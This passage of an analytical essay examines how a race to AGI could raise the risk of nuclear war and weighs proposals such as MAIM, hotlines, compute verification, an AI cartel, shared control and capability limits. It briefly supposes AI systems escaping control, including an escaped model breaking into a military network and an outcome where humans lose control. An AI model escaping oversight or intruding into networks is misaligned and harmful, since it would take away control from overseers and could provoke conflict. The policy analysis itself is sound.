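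Binding commitments would address that second cause. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could verifiably build a treaty into their automated armed forces, or let independent "treaty bots" enforce it. In the earlier bargaining example, both states preferred a payment of 0.45 a year to war, but the deal failed because the rising state would stop paying. A machine that nobody could override would keep the payments going. If such machines bound every major power, they would come close to creating a singleton by agreement instead of conquest. The nearest historical attempts are discouraging, because the League of Nations and the United Nations each came out of a world war, as Bostrom observes.

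The same technology could make threats irrevocable. A state might programme its forces to retaliate whatever the consequences for itself, which could strengthen deterrence. But if two states each made an unbreakable commitment never to back down over Taiwan, the first clash could become a war that neither government could stop. Reckless groups could also use such threats for blackmail.

A state about to dominate its rivals has the most difficulty making credible commitments. A penalty that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer, and the country's leaders, or their aims, may change once they have overwhelming power. Patell and Guest consider having the United States keep many of its AI chips in a foreign country, which could destroy them if America attacked a rival. However, an aggressive government might seize the chips at the same time as it attacked.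 They also consider "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. A promise built into one AI system would be worth little if that system could help design a successor without it.

Timing may be the most serious obstacle to a deal to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that before anyone knows who will win, both the United States and China should prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share. The technology that could enforce a deal may therefore arrive only when the winner no longer wants one.

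Abundance might make winning less important. Suppose cooperation would make the world economy ten times larger, while a struggle for dominance would only double it. If today's economy is 1 unit, a state that cooperated and received a fifth of the total would have 2 units, compared with an expected 1 from an even chance of taking everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and to fight fewer wars. But Europe was richer than it had ever been when it went to war in 1914. Governments also care about their strength relative to rivals. A state with a fifth of a vast economy would still have reason to worry if the country with the other four fifths could use it to build a missile defence.

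### Where the risk would settle

The table continues the earlier example, in which the yearly risk is 0.5 percent for four years and 3 percent during the six-year window. It uses the same formula for total hazard, and the rates for the following 20 years are guesses.

| Outcome | Nuclear arsenals afterwards | Later yearly risk | Chance of nuclear war over 30 years | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state dominates | Few or none, under one owner | 0.05% | 19% | A peak, then a lasting fall |
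| Parity | Secure, and perhaps much larger | 0.5% | 26% | A peak, then a return to the old level |
| Advantage keeps changing hands | Larger and on higher alert | 3% | Just over 55% | A lasting rise |
| Humans lose control | Out of human hands | 0.05% | 19% | A peak, then a lasting fall |

If technology slowed after ten years of changing advantage and the risk fell back to 0.5 percent, the 30-year chance of war in the third row would be just over 42 percent, and the rise in risk would have been a very wide peak.

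If the four outcomes are equally likely, the expected yearly risk just after the six-year window is about 0.9 percent. That is far below 3 percent, so the risk would probably have peaked, but it is nearly twice the level before the window. More than four fifths of the 0.9 percent comes from the outcome in which the advantage keeps changing hands.

The contest seems most likely to end in parity, because AI is easy to copy and nuclear weapons let a weaker state hold out. But the advantage would probably shift between states several times before then. In that case, nuclear risk would peak later, and stay high for longer, than expected from accounts that stop at the arrival of AGI.

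## Measures to keep crises stable before arrival

Governments and companies could try to lower any of the four factors behind the extra hazard: B, the chance that leaders think a rival is close to a decisive lead; A, the chance that they then attack; N, the chance that the attack turns nuclear; and M, the risk from misread crises. The best-known proposal would raise A in the hope of lowering the others.

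### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI, and that a rival that lost control of its AI would be just as dangerous. Each power would therefore threaten to disable any project that seemed likely to lead to either outcome. The threats would escalate from covert sabotage of training runs, through open cyberattacks, to missiles or bombs. A government that knows this sequence is less likely to mistake a milder step for the start of a general war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would also place data centres far from cities and let rivals see into them.

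The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the threat therefore works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. They hope it will hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can verify what their rivals are doing.

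Deterring a state from racing is harder than stopping its project. A state that gives up the race loses its project, but so does a state that races and suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. Let s be the chance that sabotage works, V the value of winning, and C whatever sabotage costs the victim beyond the project itself. Racing is better than giving up when

(1 − s) × V > s × C

If a state loses nothing when its project is sabotaged (C = 0), any chance of escaping sabotage makes racing worthwhile. If success is worth 10 (V = 10) and sabotage works 90% of the time (s = 0.9), the loss must be above about 1.1 to deter racing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a racing state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that by ignoring repeated warnings it would justify more serious steps against it. Those steps would add the penalty needed for deterrence, but they are also the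 ones most likely to lead to war.

MAIM's effect on nuclear risk depends on which factors it changes. With B at 0.5, A at 0.25 and N at 0.2, the extra hazard was 2.5 percentage points a year. Suppose MAIM doubles A to 0.5. If it also discourages bids for dominance, so that B falls to 0.1, and keeps attacks small, so that N falls to 0.05, the extra hazard falls to 0.25 points. If B and N don't change, it rises to 5 points. As a rough guide to the odds, Delaney's estimates imply a 25 percent chance that China fears American superintelligence, acts against it and makes the United States back down, and a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down.

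No government has adopted Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. The hacking units it needs already exist, but the United States and China would need long negotiations to agree on an escalation ladder, and they have not started them.

### The missing threshold

A week after the proposal appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that nobody would know when a rival's project had reached the critical moment. They thought the arrangement "could be highly unstable", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr restates their other objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat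 at the top of the escalation ladder is not credible. And a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike, which gives states a reason to hurry.

Other critics doubt that governments would see enough of a rival's progress, or fear it enough, for the threat to work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* questions whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart.

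Hendrycks and Khoja propose a specific red line, fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act, and they think it could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. They concede that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, but argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't defined "sufficiently", yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

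The comparison with the power grid is weak because everyone notices a blackout, while a recursion would take place inside a building that looked the same as before. A laboratory could also gain most of the speed that frightens its rival without crossing the line, because AI that does 90 percent of the research can make it up to ten times as fast while people still do the other tenth. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses an earlier proposal with the same weakness. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. His proposal requires a stage of progress that outsiders can detect and can interrupt in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

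Hendrycks and Khoja propose using talks to clarify the red lines over time. If talks failed, they say, a rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed one. Soviet leaders tried something similar in 1969, when their threats led China to negotiate but also to put its nuclear forces on full alert.

MAIM's defenders are more persuasive when they argue that most of the dangers its critics describe come from the AI race itself. Governments will be tempted to sabotage a frightening project whether or not anyone has named the practice, and a state that understands why its training run failed is probably safer than one left guessing. This argument supports talks about which activities cause alarm, but not threats to bomb data centres.

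Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But most of MAIM's critics at RAND want these projects to be better protected.

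### Three ways to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the options by how they change an attacker's calculation. A state can try to lower A by making an attack likely to fail, making the consequences too harmful to the attacker, or making peace more attractive.

A state can make an attack fail by defending, hiding, hardening or duplicating the targets. Most of the cost comes at the start, and a defence that leaves a few weak points may achieve little, because the attacker will choose them. Mueller adds that a defence deters poorly when an attacker loses almost nothing by trying. In the earlier example, a year's delay was worth 1.8 to a state that feared subjugation. If defences cut the attacker's chance of success from 90 to 10 percent, the expected gain from an attempt falls from 1.62 to 0.18. That would deter sabotage with an expected loss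 of 1, but not a cyberattack with an expected loss of 0.1.

Threats of retaliation are cheaper for the United States and China because both already have the forces to carry them out. These threats work against bombing but work poorly against attacks that the victim cannot trace. A precise red line makes a threat more believable, but it also lets a rival know how far it can safely go. Placing valuable sites near civilians makes escalation look more likely, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, advises keeping them away from civilians.

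Reassurance addresses the despair that can lead a state to attack against bad odds, as Japan did in 1941. It could include joint research, technology exchanges, or an international project that shared control of advanced AI. Mueller thinks even a project without China might reassure the Chinese government if US allies seemed likely to restrain the United States. But reputations change slowly, and foreign governments will judge the United States by its actions when they conflict with its words.

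These approaches conflict. A state cannot maximise its protection while staying vulnerable to reassure its rival, and shared technology may help the recipient attack. Mueller therefore favours steps that interfere little with the other approaches, such as getting better at tracing secret attacks and no longer exaggerating what AGI will do for the country that gets it first. Officials could stop exaggerating immediately at no cost, which would lower B directly, but AI companies get more attention and have investors to impress. President Trump's order to call all AI "Super Intelligence" also works against this effort.

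### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller propose a national strategy, AGI Rideout, that relies mainly on making attacks fail. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to quickly develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep American options open whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

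A government that expects to survive coming second in the race to advanced AI has less reason to attack the leader. RAND researchers gave some support to this in July 2026, arguing that even modest advantages in resilience could let a country that loses that race pull ahead later. If leaders believed this, B would fall because being first would no longer look decisive. American resilience would also lower A in Beijing by making an attack on American AI less useful.

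*ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous critique, raises two serious objections. The first is that Beijing could take the hardening of American data centres as preparation for a bid for dominance. Whether it would depends on how the United States protects itself. As Mueller points out, spare transformers and backup data centres threaten nobody. Moving a project to a secret site, however, would make a rival more uncertain and could raise both B and M. The second objection is that if AI improved itself fast enough, a country that survived the transition might only postpone its defeat. This applies to almost every measure short of stopping the leader.

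Rideout is still a proposal. According to the critique, it includes a new agency to respond to AI threats and an intelligence centre to watch rivals' programmes. Setting these up might take a year or two, and spreading out an industry's data centres and power supplies would take several more years.

Mazarr proposes combining resilience with formal pledges by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI. He accepts that there is too little trust for pledges alone to solve the problem, but thinks other agreements could build on them. His plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers total dominance. If takeoff were fast instead, a pledge would be easy to break.

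### Nuclear forces, command systems and human control

Leaders who trust their own ability to retaliate can lose an AI race without expecting to be conquered, and can wait when they receive a doubtful warning of attack. Secure nuclear forces therefore lower both B and M. Fearon says that making retaliatory forces more robust is almost the only way to reduce the danger of a first strike, and thinks this is possible. Adding decoys, netting and patrols takes months, while building a new class of submarines takes more than a decade.

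Making forces larger or more alert can frighten a rival, so it matters how a country does it. If China sent its mobile launchers out of their bases for the first time during a crisis, American officials might think it was preparing to fire them, but the same movement would mean little if the launchers already moved every week in peacetime. China is building up its forces quickly, and Russia and the United States are replacing theirs, all mainly for reasons other than AGI.

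Command systems need similar protection. A state can disconnect them from outside networks and give commanders several independent ways to send an order. Fearon would prioritize redundant communications and secure control systems even with today's technology. Disconnected systems can still be attacked, as when the Stuxnet program damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, which had no internet connection. Someone probably carried the program in on a portable drive. Disconnection also makes software harder to update. Installing separate links takes years, and outsiders can't judge how well any nuclear power has done it because the details are secret.

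A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is much quicker to make. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, and Congress wrote the principle into American policy in December 2024. Biden and Xi did not agree on inspections or detailed rules, and Russia was not part of their statement. The three leaders who met in Shenzhen in November 2026 promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which would be an obvious place to extend the commitment.

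The promise lowers M, though by less than it appears to. It rules out a machine launching by itself, but still allows a president to decide within six minutes using AI-generated advice. If new AI sensors produced ten times as many false alarms, officers who now reject 90 percent of them would have to reject 99 percent to let through the same number. A promise might even backfire if governments relied on it and left officers no time to check anything.

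### Hotlines and notice of AI advances

A hotline lowers M and N by letting leaders explain an accident or agree to stop. The equipment can be installed in weeks, but the hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

States also warn each other of events that might look like attacks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give notice of long-range missile tests, and China told the United States before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Such warnings can fail. Norway had told Russia about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated.

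An equivalent for AI could cover accidents or achievements, with very different effects. If an escaped American model broke into a Chinese military network, a quick message with technical details might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, especially if the two governments had already handled smaller incidents this way. The message would not prove this, since an attacker could send the same one.

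Announcing a major advance might do more harm than good. Within hours, an official announcement could make Chinese leaders certain enough of an American lead to approve an attack they had thought unjustified. Saying nothing is also dangerous, because rumours would spread instead. Routinely exchanging test results, starting while neither side is close to transformative AI, would probably be safer than a sudden announcement shortly before it arrives.

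No such arrangement exists between Washington and Beijing. The Cipher Brief's *The AI race won't be won by the best model* describes AI and chips as central to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, and the two presidents told officials to set up a channel for further talks. Agreeing on a list of contacts for AI accidents would be a modest first use of the channel.

### Checking how computers are used

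Most agreements to limit AI would need a way to check compliance. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors could start with hardware. Chips could report their location, and inspectors could examine records of what a data centre had run. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest inspections by AI systems, which might check a site without passing its secrets to people. If these checks worked, they would lower B by showing that a rival was not close, and M by removing grounds for suspicion.

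Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's objection about secrecy applies here. Governments let inspectors into nuclear power stations partly because the inspectors learn little about the country's other weapons, but inspectors of AI might need to see a model's algorithms and data.

Better algorithms also weaken any limit on computing. If they halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a cap that stays the same for three years lets a laboratory build a system that would once have needed eight times as much computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had usually estimated. Inspectors who counted chips could therefore miss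 much of a laboratory's progress.

A serious system would probably take several years to negotiate and install, and no treaty provides for one. The system could backfire by giving an attacker a list of data centres, or by revealing that a rival was about to win.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI easier to recognise, rather than limiting AI itself. Their proposed "cartel" of leading states and companies would require military AI to carry a digital mark, run on special chips or stay on separate networks, and would audit its members. Outsiders would have to follow the rules to buy the members' technology.

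The cited precedent for distinguishing military from civilian technology is the rocket. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in remote underground silos to protect them, while civilian agencies kept launchers above ground to carry heavier loads. Rivals could then tell the two apart, although nobody had planned the change for that purpose.

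AI companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed out. AI companies that want government contracts could face similar pressure.

The cartel would mainly lower M, by making an ordinary commercial data centre look less suspicious. But a mark proves only that a marked system is military. A state that wanted to cheat would leave the mark off, so the cartel would depend on audits, which bring back the problem of secrets. Vaynman and Volpe also acknowledge that the arrangement works only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain an overwhelming advantage, since otherwise cheating would be too tempting. Leaders who see AGI as a decisive prize would therefore stay out or cheat, and they are the ones who make the approach window dangerous. The closest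 arrangement in late 2026, the accord signed at the White House in September, includes only American companies and does not separate military from civilian AI.

### Sharing power as well as benefits

A leading state could promise its rivals cheap medicines, access to its models or a share of its profits. These benefits might make second place bearable, but the leader could withdraw them at any time. In the earlier bargaining example, the rising state could get 8.5 by fighting next year and only 5.5 by keeping the deal that both sides preferred. Its promise to keep the deal would be believable only if breaking it carried a penalty of more than 3.

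Sharing power is one way to create that cost. Rivals could hold some of the chips that a joint AI project needs, or vote on which systems it trains and how governments use them. Mueller notes that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Joint control would also make it hard for the leader to carry on alone. If it succeeded, it would lower B and A more than any other measure here, because losing the race would no longer leave a country at the winner's mercy.

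Shared control of transformative AI is the hardest measure to arrange, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered it. The leading country would give its rival knowledge and computing power that the rival could use against it. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. A similar dispute over AI could last for years, but the best time for a deal is before anyone knows who will win.

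### Limiting the pace of AI

Leading AI companies have begun to discuss slowing down. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki wanted industry-wide limits on development. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that laboratories would need safeguards before each increase in capability.

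Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (the typical probability the model gives to the correct next word)

A model that typically gives the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. An agreed limit would set a minimum perplexity, which laboratories could lower as their safeguards improved.

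Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expects such a limit to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. This is a serious flaw for nuclear stability because a government that checked only perplexity might believe a rival was making no progress when it was, and then suddenly discover the truth.

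Whether slowing down would help depends partly on when it happened. A six-year window with 2.5 extra percentage points of risk a year adds 0.15 to the total hazard. If an agreement extended the window to ten years without reducing the annual risk, it would add 0.25. If both sides could verify the limit and the extra risk fell to 0.5 points a year, the ten years would add 0.05. For a ten-year window to be safer than a six-year one, the average extra risk per year has to fall by more than 40 percent.

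A slowdown during takeoff is most likely to meet that test. It could sharply lower the peak risk, because a gradual loss of power is much less likely to cause war than a sudden one. A slowdown years earlier, when leaders are already anxious but power is not yet shifting quickly, would mostly lengthen the window, unless governments used the time to secure their forces.

The end of a pause could also be dangerous, because progress might jump. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year during a three-year pause, laboratories would restart with eight times as many. If only American companies paused, they could lose their lead within eight months, because the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind. That might calm the Chinese government, but it would give the American government its first good reason to fear losing the race to transformative AI.

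Companies could announce a common limit within months, but one with Chinese laboratories and reliable checks would probably take years. By early December 2026, the proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic had not led to an agreement.

### What is worth doing if there is no peak

In the earlier 30-year example, a measure that lowered nuclear risk from every cause by a tenth would reduce the chance of war by 2.3 percentage points if risk peaks and by 1.3 if it does not. A measure that halved only the extra risk from the AI race would reduce the chance by 5.8 points if risk peaks and would have no effect otherwise. Even if it never backfires, this specialised measure is the better choice only if the chance of a peak is above about 27 percent. MAIM, the cartel and shared control of AI are specialised measures. Limits on the pace of AI have a separate justification, because they might also prevent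 a loss of control.

The table ranks the general measures by how much they would probably help over the next decade.

| Rank | Measure | Factors it lowers | Time needed | Value without an AI race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear forces and command systems that can survive an attack | B and M | Months for decoys and patrols, a decade or more for submarines | Less pressure to launch on a doubtful warning |
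| 2 | Human control of launch, with more time to decide | M | Weeks for a promise, years for new procedures | Fewer wars by mistake |
| 3 | Hotlines and notice of accidents | M and N | Weeks to months | A way to stop a clash over Taiwan |
| 4 | Resilient AI infrastructure and better tracing of attacks | A and M | One to several years | Protection from criminals, storms and power cuts |
| 5 | Modest official claims about AGI | B | None | Little, but it costs nothing |

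Survivable forces rank first because they work even if diplomacy fails or a rival cheats, and each government can improve its own without waiting for an agreement. Human control ranks above hotlines because leaders who have no time to think can't use a hotline. The ranking would change if cost mattered most, since a hotline costs far less than a submarine.
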